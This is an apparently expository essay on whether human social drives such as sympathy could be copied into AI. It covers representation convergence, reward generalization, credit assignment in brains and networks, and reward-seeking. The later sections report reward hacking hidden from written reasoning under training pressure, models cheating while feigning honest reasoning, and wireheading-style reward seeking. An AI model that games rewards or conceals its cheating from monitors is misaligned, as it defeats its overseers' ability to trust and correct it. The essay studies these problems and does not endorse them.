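*Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires* (Byrnes, 2025) examines this second danger in more detail. In 2023, Byrnes proposed finding a concept such as "human flourishing" in an AI, marking it as highly desirable and limiting any later changes to the AI's desires. He has since become more pessimistic about the plan. A concept is a loose set of associations, and new technology can create cases that fit some but not others. When people consider whether a strange new way of life counts as flourishing, they ask whether it seems good to them, which makes the concept look more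 dependable than it is. An AI without human social drives couldn't do the same. It might form a preference almost at random, or replace the old concept with new ones that it didn't care about.

A commenter replied that language models such as Claude Opus can already reason in detail about somewhat unfamiliar moral cases, using intuitions from human text and later training. The commenter also attributed much of morality to culture, since for most of history people lived alongside slaves without compassion. Byrnes anticipated the first point in the post, arguing that the internet is full of science fiction and people's reactions to it, so a bizarre scenario may be less new to a language model than it looks. This makes the disagreement hard to settle by experiment, because any case a researcher thinks of may resemble something already written.

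People face the dilemma too, and Byrnes thinks the brain has a partial solution. It has a learned detector for thoughts about people. Like the concept finder, the detector learns only at certain times, in this case when a face or voice shows that someone is present. At other times it still responds but doesn't change. Byrnes imagines a supernatural being who offers to get his spouse a bubble tea in exchange for vaporizing a planet of peaceful aliens. Nobody would know, but he would refuse, because the thought of their suffering is itself unpleasant. If the detector also learned when nobody was there, he might gradually stop feeling anything for those he couldn't see.

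An engineer could give an artificial network the same rule about when to learn without copying the cortex's learning algorithm. The rule would not remove the dilemma, because the network's concepts could still change between encounters with people. Byrnes finds both options intuitively unacceptable, but leans toward continued updating because people do this. He hopes that an AI with good values would use foresight to protect those values.

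### Do different networks form the same concepts?

The interpretability method works only if the network has a concept of a friend's pleasure for the engineers to find. Huh and colleagues (2024) gave a reason to expect such a concept when they argued, in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, that networks trained on different data and for different purposes are converging on a shared statistical model of reality. A photograph and its caption describe the same world, so a vision network and a language model should come to organize their knowledge in similar ways. From this, *The Platonic Brain* (2026) predicts that more capable networks will also become more like the human brain.

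To test the hypothesis, researchers show pictures to one network and the matching captions to another, then compare the patterns of activity inside them. One measure looks at each item's nearest neighbors, meaning the items with the most similar patterns:

overlap = (1/n) Σᵢ |Aᵢ ∩ Bᵢ| / k

where n is the number of items, and Aᵢ and Bᵢ are the k nearest neighbors of item i in the two networks. If k is 10 and a wedding photograph shares four neighbors with its caption, that item scores 0.4. Other measures compare the overall geometry of the patterns, including the distances between them.

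*Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) found that two features of large networks had inflated many of these scores. Large networks use more numbers to represent each item, which makes even unrelated networks look alike on geometric measures. They also have more layers, and researchers usually report the best match between any two layers, so having more pairs to compare makes a high score by chance more likely. To correct for both, Gröger and colleagues shuffled the items so that the captions no longer matched the pictures, used the resulting scores to set a threshold, and counted only the similarity above it. If the threshold is 0.30 and the real score is 0.37, the corrected score is 0.07 out of a possible 0.70, or 0.1.

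Across 204 pairs of vision and language networks, tested on 1,024 pictures with text, the correction lowered the correlation between a language model's ability and its similarity to vision networks from 0.86 to 0.45 on a common geometric measure. On the nearest-neighbor measure, the correlation stayed near 0.85. More capable networks are therefore more alike in which things they represent as close together, but there is little evidence that they are more alike in how close those things are.

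In reply, *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) argued that the agreement isn't limited to near neighbors. For each network, the study found the shortest set of links that connects all the items, then counted how many links two networks shared. Agreement on these links also generally rose with ability. It weakened when the links had to be similar in length too, but these tests were very strict. At the middle of three settings, a shared link lost almost two-thirds of its weight if its lengths in the two networks differed by 1%, so the networks' distances might still roughly match.

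These results are encouraging for an engineer who wants to find a concept in the robot's network. If the network groups laughter, thanks and pleased faces together as people do, the engineer should be able to locate that group. But the tests used pictures, videos and text. A robot that plans how to please a friend would need a network that predicts the effects of actions, and *Platonic Representation Hypothesis on World Models* (2026) notes that convergence in such networks remains largely unexplored.

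### How similarity spreads a reward

Distances matter because learners apply what they learn from one reward to similar cases. Wynn, Sucholutsky and Griffiths (2023), in *Learning Human-like Representations to Enable Learning Human Values*, studied a learner that predicts how people will rate a new action from their ratings of similar ones. In the simplest case, the learner has tried two actions and the new one is equally similar to both:

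predicted rating = g(y₁ + y₂) / (1 + p)

where y₁ and y₂ are the ratings received, g is the new action's similarity to each of the first two, and p is their similarity to each other. Suppose the robot gets −10 for stealing candy and −10 for stealing a toy, and p is 0.2. If it considers stealing money 0.6 similar to both, it predicts −10 for that too. If it considers the similarity only 0.1, it predicts about −1.7 and may go ahead.

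Wynn and colleagues used descriptions of 50 actions, such as refusing to pay a taxi driver or stealing a quarter from a shopkeeper. They asked 200 people to rate the actions for qualities including morality, compassion and honesty. Another 200 people and 20 language models judged how similar the actions were. The learner's method stayed the same, and only its table of similarities changed. It practiced on 25 of the actions for 1,000 steps, with the human ratings as its reward, and then chose among the other 25 without further learning.

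The learner generally did better on the new actions when its similarity table was closer to people's. The correlation between the table's closeness to human judgments and the average rating of the learner's choices was 0.63 for morality, 0.53 for compassion and 0.41 for honesty. Humanlike similarities did not help the learner predict how difficult people would find an action. The learner chose about 18 immoral actions in 1,000 steps when its table was made from people's own judgments, compared with 438 when the table was based on the length of each description.

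The evidence that humanlike similarities let a learner learn from fewer examples is weaker. Wynn and colleagues measured learning speed only in simulations, where learners with better tables learned faster. But they calculated the perfect table from the same moral scores that the learner was trying to discover, so its advantage was largely built in. In the tests with human ratings, every learner got the same amount of practice, and those with more humanlike tables generalized better.

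Such a simple statistical method benefited even though it is nothing like a brain, which is promising for the transplant. But the researchers supplied the similarities, whereas the robot's network would have to develop its own. Even GPT-4, the most humanlike language model in the study, produced judgments that correlated only 0.40 with people's.

### When two features occur together

Even a network with humanlike concepts may attach a reward to the wrong one. In 2022, Langosco and colleagues trained agents to play CoinRun, a video game, with the coin always at the far end of the level. When they put the coin somewhere else, the agents often ignored it and ran to the end. Reaching the end and getting the coin had always brought the same reward during training, so the agents' own biases determined which they learned to pursue. In the robot's household, a smile and a friend's happiness go together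 almost as reliably, so the robot might learn to pursue the smile instead of the happiness.

Researchers call this *goal misgeneralization*. *Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires* treats it as a result of stopping updates too early, which is one side of the updating dilemma. More training with the coin in different places could have taught the agents the difference, but an engineer has to think of the difference first.

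Networks tend to learn simple patterns first, so some researchers hope they will favor the intended goal because it is simpler. But Byrnes doubts that "don't mislead people" is simpler than "don't get caught misleading people", since both require the AI to know what someone believes. He expects the AI to learn the second rule first, and to learn to seem honest more easily than to be honest. If he is right, stopping the training early would not help.

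More recent work has examined the biases a language model brings to reward training. Developers often use a *reward model*, a network that scores answers in place of human judges. They make it by training an existing language model on people's choices between pairs of answers. In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) studied ten leading reward models based on Meta's Llama or Google's Gemma. They gave each model 54 prompts, such as a request to name the greatest thing ever in one word, and recorded how it scored every possible one-word answer in its vocabulary.

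The Llama group gave relatively high scores to words about individual success and freedom, and the Gemma group to words about love and friendship. The difference was medium, at 0.40 to 0.43 standard deviations. On average, five of the ten highest-scoring answers in the Gemma group concerned relationships and none concerned individual success or freedom. In the Llama group, an average of 3.7 concerned relationships and 2.3 concerned individual success or freedom.

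Christian and colleagues then trained their own reward models from small versions of Llama and Gemma, using identical data and settings. With about 77,000 human choices, the gap narrowed during the first third of training but then persisted. In further tests, roughly 100,000 choices largely removed it. With that many choices, reward models based on a third language model, Qwen, still differed from both others. Another research group's reward models, based on Llama and Gemma, still differed strikingly after more than 630,000 choices, possibly because that group's method preserves more of the original language model.

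The difference was already present in versions of Llama and Gemma that had only learned to predict text. In 21 comparisons between later versions of different sizes, Llama always leaned more toward "freedom" and Gemma toward "love", and the gap generally grew with size. Larger networks may still differ in which things they rate best, even as they become more alike in which things they treat as similar.

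Llama and Gemma differ in their training text as well as their design, so these experiments don't show how much of the bias comes from the learner itself. Scoring a word highly is also very different from caring about what it stands for. But if a drive works on a pretrained network as these human choices did, its effect will depend partly on what the network already favors. The same reward for a friend's smile could then make one robot more protective of its time with the friend and another more protective of the friend's independence.

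## How brains and backpropagation assign credit

A reward for a friend's smile leads to learning only if some process determines what to change in response. At the dinner described earlier, a child passed the bread, told a joke and knocked over a glass, and then her friend laughed. Her brain has to work out which of those actions caused the laugh, and which of its connections to strengthen as a result. A learner can be good at solving one of these problems and bad at solving the other.

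### Which choice earned the reward?

Part of the brain's answer is dopamine, a chemical that cells in the midbrain release over wide areas. The standard theory is that dopamine signals a reward prediction error:

δₜ = rₜ + γV(sₜ₊₁) − V(sₜ)

where rₜ is the reward, V(s) is the value estimate of a situation and γ is the discount factor. Suppose the child's estimate just before the laugh was 0.6, the laugh is worth 1 and she expects nothing more afterward. The error is then 0.4. If no laugh had come, it would have been −0.6. Dudhabhate and Costa (2026), in *A brief history of dopamine prediction errors*, describe how the theory took hold after researchers found that midbrain dopamine neurons fire much as this formula predicts. They call it one of the most influential ideas in neuroscience, though not an uncontroversial one.

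The error doesn't identify the action responsible. For that, a learner can keep an *eligibility trace*, a fading mark on each recent choice. *Reward Prediction-Error Fidelity*, a paper that applies reinforcement learning to behavioral therapy for autism, gives the usual version for an actor-critic learner:

H(s, a) ← H(s, a) + αδₜeₜ(s, a)

eₜ(s, a) = γλeₜ₋₁(s, a) + (1 if the learner has just chosen a in s, otherwise 0)

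Here H is the strength of the learner's preference for action a in situation s, α is the learning rate, e is the trace, and λ is a number between 0 and 1 that helps set how fast the trace fades. With γ at 0.9 and λ at 0.8, the trace shrinks to 0.72 of its previous value at each step. The glass, which the child knocked over last, gets a credit of 1, the joke gets 0.72 and the bread gets 0.52. If α is 0.1 and the error is 0.4, her preference for knocking over glasses rises by 0.04 and her preference for joking by 0.029. If the joke made her friend laugh, most of the credit has gone to the wrong actions, and she will need more dinners to correct this.

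Mice make the same sort of mistake and then correct it. Tang, Paixao and colleagues (2023), in *Dynamic behaviour restructuring mediates dopamine-dependent credit assignment*, fitted mice with wireless motion sensors and sorted each animal's movements into about 34 types. They picked one type per mouse and used light to make dopamine neurons fire whenever the mouse performed it. In 15 mice whose neurons responded to the light, the chosen movement became more common after only 10 to 15 stimulations. At first, similar movements and movements made a few seconds before the chosen one also became more common. With more stimulation, the mice narrowed their behavior down to the movement that triggered the light. Ten control mice, whose neurons didn't respond to the light, showed no such change.

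When Tang and colleagues switched the stimulation to a different movement, the mice learned the new movement and the old one returned to its original frequency. When the dopamine depended on a sequence of two movements far apart in time, the mice refined the later movement before the earlier one. We would expect both results from a fading trace. They also suggest that a child's early mistakes about what pleases her friend need not last if she keeps getting evidence against them.

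A trace mainly credits recent choices. If each step lasts a second, a choice made 15 seconds before the reward keeps less than 1% of its credit. Yet children do learn to hide presents until a birthday, and they could do so through their value estimates. Once a child has learned that watching a friend unwrap a present is good, she can learn to value having one wrapped and hidden. Her value estimate then rises as she finishes wrapping, and that rise is an immediate positive error. People may also reason about delays. *Information uncertainty influences learning strategy from sequentially delayed rewards* contrasts a fading trace with a strategy that keeps two separate prediction errors, one for the choice just made and one for the choice two trials back. Someone using the second strategy has to know, or guess, how long rewards take to arrive.

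Recent experiments suggest that dopamine signals more than the textbook reward prediction error. Costa, Shimbo and colleagues (2025), in *Striatal dopamine signals errors in prediction across different informational domains*, recorded dopamine release in rats that were learning which neutral cue followed which, before either cue was linked to reward. Dopamine tracked errors in those predictions too, so it seems to help rats learn a world model as well as preferences. An engineer who copied dopamine only as a reward signal would leave out its role in learning the world model, although an artificial network can learn one in other ways.

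The error may also leave out part of what the animal expects. According to *Dopamine encodes deep network teaching signals for individual learning trajectories*, dopamine in one part of the striatum fits the reward minus a prediction that is based only on the current stimulus and ignores what the animal expects from the setting. Suppose a laugh is worth 1, and the child expects 0.5 of that because she has told a joke and 0.3 because her friend is always cheerful in this kitchen. The textbook error subtracts both expectations, which leaves 0.2, while the partial error subtracts only the first, which leaves 0.5. If children's brains work this way, the child's brain would keep crediting the joke after a learner using the textbook error had attributed much of the laughter to the kitchen.

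### Rewarding whole answers

Engineers often train language models by a different method. A *policy gradient* adjusts a network's connections so that actions that turned out well become more likely:

Δθ = α · A · ∇ log π(a | s)

where θ stands for all the connection strengths, π(a | s) is the probability that the network chooses action a in situation s, and A, the *advantage*, is how much better the result was than some baseline. The symbol ∇ stands for the direction in which to change the connections to raise that probability fastest. For a language model, each action is the choice of the next *token*, which is a word or part of a word.

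An actor-critic learner gets its baseline from the critic. Group Relative Policy Optimization, or GRPO, which the Chinese company DeepSeek introduced in 2024, does without a critic. The model writes several answers to the same question, a scorer gives each one a reward, and the method compares each reward with the group's average:

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − average reward) / standard deviation of the rewards

If one of four answers scores 1 and the others score 0, the average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.433. The winning answer's advantage is 0.75 / 0.433, or about 1.73, and each losing answer's is about −0.58. Every token of the winning answer then gets the same 1.73, whether it was the key step in the argument or a pointless aside. (The full method also limits how far one update can move the model.)

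The robot could learn this way only in a simulation that ran the same dinner four times. Suppose that the friend laughs at just one of the four, and that the robot did there exactly what the child did:

| Action | Credit from the child's trace | Credit under GRPO |
|---|---|---|
| Knocked over a glass, just before the laugh | 1 | 1.73 |
| Told a joke, one step earlier | 0.72 | 1.73 |
| Passed the bread, two steps earlier | 0.52 | 1.73 |

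The two columns are on different scales, because the child's credits still have to be multiplied by the prediction error, so the meaningful difference is the pattern within each column. GRPO ignores timing, but it can separate the joke from the robot's other actions by comparing attempts. If the robot passed the bread at all four dinners, passing bread gets 1.73 once and −0.58 three times, which cancels out. If it knocked over a glass at the winning dinner and at one losing dinner, the glass keeps a net credit of about 1.15. Only the joke, which the robot told just at the winning dinner, keeps the full 1.73. Repeated dinners do roughly the same for the child. If all four dinners end in laughter, every advantage is zero and the robot learns nothing, much as the child learns nothing from a fully expected smile.

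With enough dinners, both learners should come to favor jokes, but they may differ in what else they learn. A trace gives most credit to whatever regularly comes just before a smile, such as leaning closer or watching the friend's face. The child might grow fond of those moments, and later come to care about the plans that lead to them, as her value estimates spread backward in time. GRPO gives just as much credit to the preparations, including any planning the robot wrote down before it acted, so the robot might come to favor a whole routine that ends in a smile, with no special attachment to the moments when its friend is in front of it. Both accounts are guesses, and neither settles whether the learner ends up wanting the friend's happiness, the smile or the reward itself.

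Engineers also adopted eligibility traces for artificial learners decades ago, so the contrast isn't really between brains and networks. They could train the robot with a trace and a critic. If they think timing matters for values, they can copy the child's timing without copying her cortex.

### Which connections should change?

It is harder to copy the way the brain chooses among connections, because nobody is sure how it does so. Artificial networks use backpropagation, which works out how much a small change in each connection would change the error. Writing L for the *loss*, a measure of the total error, the rule is

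Δw = −α ∂L/∂w

Imagine a tiny network in the robot with one input, which has the value 1 when the friend is present. A connection of strength w leads from it to a single hidden unit. From there, a connection of strength a leads to the prediction that she will laugh at a joke, and one of strength b to the prediction that she will welcome help. All three strengths are 1, so the network predicts 1 for both. One evening she welcomes the help but doesn't laugh. If L is half the sum of the squared errors, then

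∂L/∂w = (error about laughing × a) + (error about help × b) = (1 × 1) + (0 × 1) = 1

With α at 0.2, w falls to 0.8. By a similar calculation, a falls to 0.8, while b stays at 1. The prediction of laughter drops to 0.64, as it should. But because both predictions depend on w, the prediction that she will welcome help drops to 0.8, although it was right.

The network had to use a and b, the strengths of connections further along, to calculate the change in w. This requirement is the best-known reason to doubt that brains use backpropagation. *The brain as a blueprint* (2025) explains that error signals would have to travel back through connections that exactly mirror the forward ones, but synapses, the junctions between neurons, generally carry signals in one direction. Pogodin (2020), in *Kernelized information bottleneck leads to biologically plausible 3-factor Hebbian learning*, adds that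 backpropagation alternates between a forward phase for computing and a backward phase for learning, and often needs precise labels for many examples.

Neuroscientists have a simpler candidate in the *three-factor rule*. A synapse changes according to the activity of the neuron before it, the activity of the neuron after it, and a teaching signal such as dopamine. *SpikeAEC*, a paper about a brain-inspired controller for robots, combines this with an eligibility trace at each synapse. In simplified form,

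deᵢⱼ/dt = (−eᵢⱼ + preⱼ × postᵢ) / τ

Δwᵢⱼ = η · δ · eᵢⱼ

where pre and post are the activities of the two neurons, τ sets how long the trace lasts and η is the learning rate. When the child sees that her friend looks glum and decides to tell a joke, the synapses between the neurons involved become eligible for change. If dopamine arrives soon enough, they get stronger. The rule needs only what is present at the synapse plus one broadcast signal, so it avoids the mirror-image problem.

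How quickly dopamine must arrive for learning to occur depends on whether the neurons for the chosen action stay active after the choice. In the computer models of *Distinct dopaminergic spike-timing-dependent plasticity rules are suited to different functional roles*, learning required dopamine to follow quickly if these neurons fell silent, but a long delay did little or no harm if they stayed active. A child who keeps her joke in mind while she waits for the laugh may therefore learn more from the laugh than one whose attention has moved on.

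But a broadcast signal is crude. If the child was humming when she told the joke, the synapses behind the humming get the same dopamine as those behind the joke. In a March 2026 article from MIT Brain and Cognitive Sciences, MIT neuroscientist Mark Harnett calls this kind of learning workable but inefficient, because all the neurons and synapses get basically one signal.

For that reason many researchers suspect that the cortex does something closer to backpropagation. *Backpropagation and the Brain* (Lillicrap et al., 2020) argues that the cortex's many feedback connections could nudge neurons' activity, and that each neuron could use the difference between its nudged and ordinary activity as an approximate error signal. In a passage quoted in *New Hinton Nature Paper Revisits Backpropagation* (Yuan, 2020), Lillicrap and colleagues reason that evolution would probably have favored approximating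 the gradients that backpropagation computes as closely as possible, because following them works so well in deep networks. This argument gives researchers a reason to look for such a mechanism, but it isn't evidence that the brain has one.

Modelers have since shown that brain-like circuits could assign credit. Pogodin's three-factor rules, which add a term specific to each layer of the network, did nearly as well as backpropagation at classifying images. The model in *‘Backpropagation and the brain’ realized in cortical error neuron microcircuits* has neurons that carry errors and a setting for how strongly those errors affect the rest of the circuit. When the effect is weak, the circuit learns much as backpropagation does, but when it is strong, the neurons first move toward the activity they should have had, and the circuit then learns from that activity.

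The first direct evidence of tailored error signals came from mice, in *Vectorized instructive signals in cortical dendrites during a brain-computer interface task* (Francioni, Tang and colleagues, 2025; published in *Nature* in February 2026). Nobody knows how a particular neuron contributes to a natural skill, so the experimenters devised a task that neurons controlled directly. In each of six mice, they chose two groups of four or five neurons in the cortex. Activity in one group turned a striped pattern on a screen toward a target angle, and activity in the other turned it away. The mice earned a reward for reaching the target and learned to do it within about a week.

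Francioni and colleagues compared activity in each neuron's body with activity in its distant branches, where feedback from other areas arrives. When the pattern was moving closer to the target, the branches were relatively active in the helpful neurons and relatively quiet in the unhelpful ones. This reversed when the pattern was moving away, and the result held in all six mice. A broadcast signal would have affected both groups of neurons alike. When the experimenters used light to activate inhibitory cells that act on these branches, the signals disappeared and the mice failed to learn.

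This weakens the contrast between a brain that broadcasts one signal and a network in which each connection gets its own. But the signals tracked whether the error was growing or shrinking rather than how large it was, unlike the signals in classical backpropagation. They were also faint. A classifier using the branch signals from before the outcome could tell successful trials from failures only 57% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. Francioni and colleagues leave open how far the signals change synapses rather than help with the task at that moment. And because the chosen neurons controlled the screen directly, the experiment doesn't show how the brain would pass credit back through many stages, as it must when a joke begins with a thought about a friend.

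### Does the rule change what is learned?

If two learning rules lead to the same knowledge and differ only in speed, an engineer need not worry about which one a child uses. The fairest comparison so far is in *Inferring neural activity before plasticity as a foundation for learning beyond backpropagation*, by Song, Millidge and colleagues (2024). They think the brain uses *prospective configuration*, in which neurons first settle into the activity that would have given the right answer and then adjust their connections to make that activity permanent. Backpropagation adjusts the connections first, and the activity changes as a result. Song and colleagues compared the rules on pairs of networks that would make identical predictions if they had identical connections, and tuned the learning rate separately for each rule, so the rule was the only important difference.

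In the network above, prospective configuration would fix both outputs at their actual outcomes, with the friend not laughing but welcoming the help. The hidden unit would then settle at ⅔, a compromise between the input and the two outcomes. This would make the prediction about help too low, so learning would strengthen b and weaken w and a. With α at 0.5, the prediction of laughter would fall to 0.65, about the same as under backpropagation. The prediction that the friend will welcome help would fall only to 0.93, compared with 0.80 under backpropagation. After a failed joke, a robot trained by prospective configuration would lose much less confidence in helping than one trained by backpropagation.

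In Song and colleagues' larger tests, prospective configuration learned faster than backpropagation when the network had to update after every experience, had few examples, or faced categories whose meaning kept changing. It also forgot less when the network alternated between two tasks, and earned more reward in three standard reinforcement learning tasks. Much of this advantage is speed, because backpropagation's side effects tend to disappear with more training. Engineers also reduce these effects by averaging over many examples before each update. A robot trained in simulation can learn this way, but a child can't wait for so many experiences before she learns from them.

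Two experiments with people come closer to showing a difference in *what* a learner takes from an experience. In one, people moved a stick toward a target while a force pushed it off course, in one direction when the background was blue and in the other when it was red. Later they sometimes felt the "blue" force against a red background. This changed how they moved the next time the background was blue, even more than seeing blue and feeling the wrong force did. They had apparently taken the force as a sign of the blue situation and updated what they knew about it. A small network reproduced this result with prospective configuration but not with backpropagation, which doesn't change the connections leading from a situation the network doesn't detect.

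In the other experiment, people chose between two options, one of which was rewarded more often, and from time to time the two swapped. After an unrewarded choice, a brain signal that tracks expected reward fell if the person stayed with that option but rose if they switched, so the missing reward had raised the expected reward from the other option. Again, only prospective configuration reproduced the data.

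These results don't show that backpropagation can't do the same. The networks were very small and had no memory. A transformer trained by backpropagation can work out which situation it is in from recent events, without changing any connections. The data also fit older statistical theories in which people infer a hidden state of the world, so they are stronger evidence for that kind of inference than for any particular account of synapses.

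Even a difference in learning speed could affect values, because what a learner does next depends on what it has learned so far. Suppose the child's joke falls flat and she immediately becomes more inclined to try a hug. The hug works, and from then on she has a friend who likes to be hugged. A robot that tries something else only after fifty failed jokes may by then have a friend who avoids it. The two might then come to want different things. This is only an argument. Song and colleagues measured errors, forgetting and reward, and none of their tests shows what a learner would pursue once the reward had stopped.

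### When training acts on the written reasoning

Much of a language model's reasoning is written down, so engineers can compare how training changes its reasoning with how it changes its behavior. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (2026) quotes a passage about reward hacking (scoring well without doing the task as intended) from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). The passage describes a small training run, not part of any production model, that Google analyzed to estimate what happens when training puts pressure directly on a model's written reasoning.

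During training, words associated with hacking became 61% less frequent in the model's reasoning, while signs of hacking in its solutions rose by 26%. The share of hacks that the reasoning didn't mention grew from 11.2% to 36.4%. If the signs in the solutions are a fair guide to the number of hacks, the number of unmentioned hacks roughly quadrupled. In a comparable run without the model's thoughts in view, talk of hacking stayed about the same, which is good evidence that the pressure on the reasoning caused the drop.

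A more precise way of assigning credit might not have prevented this. If writing about hacks lowered the model's score while the hacks themselves still raised it, the model could avoid the penalty by giving up hacks or by no longer writing about them. Only giving up hacks would also lose the reward they earned. Similarly, children learn to stop admitting that they took a cookie when a parent scolds them for admitting it but never checks whether any are missing.

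Sympathy Reward could fail in the same way if an engineer applied it to what the robot writes while it plans. The robot might learn to write warmly about its friend and otherwise act as before. If Byrnes is right that the drive responds to the concept itself, the child can't get the reward by composing a kind sentence that plays no part in what she thinks or feels.

A model's written reasoning can also fail to match its behavior when nobody has penalized mentions of cheating. *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* describes open-source models that learned to cheat on their training tasks. Some runs included a KL penalty, a common penalty for drifting too far from the original model. The models in those runs still learned to cheat, but they wrote their reasoning as if they were honestly solving the problem. This may be because the penalty applies to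 every token, so a model incurred less of it by keeping most of its reasoning ordinary and changing only the few tokens that did the cheating. More misbehavior spread beyond the training tasks in runs without the penalty, so the same tasks affected the models' wider behavior differently depending on how training limited the changes.

Researchers have only recently begun to measure such pressures separately. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (3 December 2026), written with co-authors from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, introduces a formal method for working out which pressures in reinforcement learning make a given trait more common. Such a method might help an engineer find out whether the robot's kind words were becoming more common because they led to kind acts or only because they scored well.

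## Whether a learner comes to want reward or the things that brought it

Credit assignment determines what a reward strengthens, but not what the learner ends up wanting. The child may come to care about her friend, while another learner with the same drive may come to care only about the reward signal. That learner would lose interest in the friend once it found an easier way to trigger the signal.

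### Reward as a cause of wants

Turner (2022) argues in *Reward is not the optimization target* that trained agents will usually not want reward itself. He calls an agent a "reward optimizer" if it reliably prefers getting the reward without doing the task to doing the task without getting the reward. For example, a household robot rewarded when its smile detector goes off would be a reward optimizer if it would rather have the detector go off in an empty room than see its friend smile while the detector was broken.

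Turner's main example is eating pizza with friends. As with shard theory's lollipop, the reward strengthens the thoughts that led to it, such as "the pizza shop is nearby". It would also strengthen the thought "this will activate my reward circuitry", but only if the person was having that thought. If a trainer presses a reward button whenever a robot puts trash in a can, the reward strengthens the robot's routines for spotting and grabbing trash. The robot may later learn what the button does, but its training has given it no motive to press the button. Turner sees no more reason to expect an early interest in reward than to expect a robot trained in a blue room to become interested in blue walls.

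One objection is that a learner would come to want reward itself, because training selects for whatever earns the most reward. Turner replies that training selects just as strongly for anything that always accompanies reward, such as trash ending up in the can when a robot is rewarded for cleaning up. A robot that already wants the trash put away also has a reason to avoid a button that gives it reward directly, because it can foresee that pressing the button would train it to press buttons and leave trash on the floor. Turner thinks this is why people usually avoid *wireheading*, or stimulating their own reward system directly.

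Turner thinks that people care about reward to some extent. He thinks most people would choose the pleasure of pizza without the pizza over the pizza without the pleasure. Presumably fewer would choose to feel that a friend was happy while she was actually miserable. The same person may therefore want the reward in some parts of life and the thing that brings it in others.

### A robot finds a shortcut

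Turner's argument depends on how the learner chooses its actions. In 2023 he added a note limiting his essay's argument to model-free policy gradients, which don't search for rewarding plans. According to *When is reward ever the optimization target*, the writer Gwern disagreed with him, arguing that a broad range of reinforcement learning algorithms do aim at reward.

The clearest case of wanting reward itself is an agent that predicts how much reward each plan will bring and picks the highest. In 2011, Ring and Orseau imagined giving idealized agents a "delusion box" that let them alter what they observed, including their reward, and showed that reward-maximizing agents would use it. *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions* (Hibbard, 2013) compares these agents to rats that, in a 1954 experiment, could press a bar to send current into the reward center of their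 own brains.

Suppose two household robots have the same training history. Each gets a reward of 1 when its camera detects a smile, and telling a friend a joke has earned that reward eight times out of ten. Then somebody leaves a tablet on the table, showing a photograph of the friend smiling. Holding the tablet up to the camera would trigger the detector every time, but neither robot has ever done it.

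The first robot learned by policy gradient. It tells a joke with probability 0.9 and picks up the tablet with probability 0.001, and it has no way of noticing that the tablet would bring more reward. If it picks up the tablet by chance, the reward of 1 is only 0.2 above a baseline of 0.8. With a learning rate of 0.1 and a separate preference for each action, the chance of the robot picking it up again rises from 0.1% to about 0.104%. Continued training could eventually make this a habit, but the robot would try the tablet only about once every thousand evenings, so it would take decades.

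The second robot has a world model and searches for the plan with the highest predicted reward. It predicts 0.8 for the joke and 1 for the tablet, so it holds up the tablet on the first evening.

If Byrnes is right that the brain is an actor-critic learner with a world model, the child falls between the two robots. She plans, but she judges her plans by what she has already learned to find good. Suppose her value estimate gives 0.6 to "my friend is pleased" and 0.4 to "I see a smiling face". A successful joke brings both, so the joke scores 0.8 × 1 = 0.8. The photograph scores only 0.4 because she knows it doesn't please her friend, so she tells the joke.

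Byrnes makes a similar point in *Plan for mediocre alignment of brain-like model-based RL AGI*. If a supervillain threatened to blow up the moon, someone who loves the moon wouldn't make himself believe that a paper circle taped to his ceiling was the moon. He would judge that plan by what he values now, and it wouldn't save the moon. People do sometimes deceive themselves for comfort, so judging plans by current values doesn't always prevent it.

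It can also wear off with experience. Suppose the child's inborn circuit did respond to the photograph and she tried it once. Her estimate would be 0.6 too low, and with a learning rate of 0.1 the weight on smiling faces would rise from 0.4 to 0.46. If she kept alternating between jokes and the photograph, the weights would drift toward 1 for the face and 0 for her friend's pleasure, at which point the photograph would score 1 and the joke 0.8. Byrnes expects something like this in a brain-like AGI. In *Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires*, he warns that learning can make an AI's motives match its reward function too closely, including the function's mistakes.

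The child has some protection against this. If her drive responds to the thought that her friend is pleased, as Byrnes proposes, a photograph will give her little reward. She may also foresee what the photograph would do to her and put it away. If an engineer copies the drive into a robot as a smile detector, the photograph will trigger it, and a robot that cannot plan will not foresee the effect.

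### When the reward stops

The tablet supplies the reward without the friend's happiness. In *Value Internalization*, Rong and Kleiman-Weiner (2024) studied the opposite case, in which the task remains but its reward stops. Their simulated agent moved around a 5-by-5 grid. A caregiver gave it a reward of 0.4 each time it reached a green square, and every step forward carried a penalty of 0.045. After 6,000 episodes, the caregiver left. An ordinary agent trained by PPO, a common policy gradient method, soon stopped reaching the square, since walking now brought only penalties.

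Another agent had an extra network that learned to predict the caregiver's rewards. After the caregiver left, the agent received these predictions as its reward. Averaged over ten runs, it kept reaching the square as often as an agent whose caregiver had stayed.

The agent could also learn something new from the internal reward. Rong and Kleiman-Weiner trained agents on grids with one obstacle, then moved them to grids with five obstacles and no caregiver. After another 6,000 episodes guided by the internal reward, these agents did better than agents that had stopped learning. Their results did not differ significantly from those of agents that still received the caregiver's real rewards.

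In a version closer to the child's situation, the caregiver rewarded the agent when *another* player reached the square, which that player could do only if the agent moved a boulder out of the way. After the caregiver left, the ordinary agent stopped helping, while the agent with the internal model continued. Both had experienced the same kind of reward in the same kind of surroundings, so the difference in their behavior came from the learner.

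The internal model lasted partly because it learned only while the caregiver was present. If it had also been trained on a reward of zero whenever the caregiver was absent, it would presumably have learned to predict zero, and the helping would have faded. Byrnes's concept finder depends on a similar rule about when to learn.

The agent with the internal model still pursued a reward, but one it generated itself. When Rong and Kleiman-Weiner trained the model on a twelfth of the data, the agent's internal reward rose after the caregiver left, but the agent reached the square less often. It had learned to walk in loops that the faulty model scored highly. Rong and Kleiman-Weiner also point out that a caregiver who rewarded the agent as soon as it moved the boulder would teach it that moving boulders was the goal. Similarly, a child whose parents praise her the moment she hands over a toy might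 learn to value handing things over, whether or not anyone wants them.

### Do language models seek reward?

Turner expected an agent to develop other motives before it ever thought about reward. A pretrained language model has learned about reward from text before its reward training begins, and Turner acknowledged in 2022 that he had not analyzed this case.

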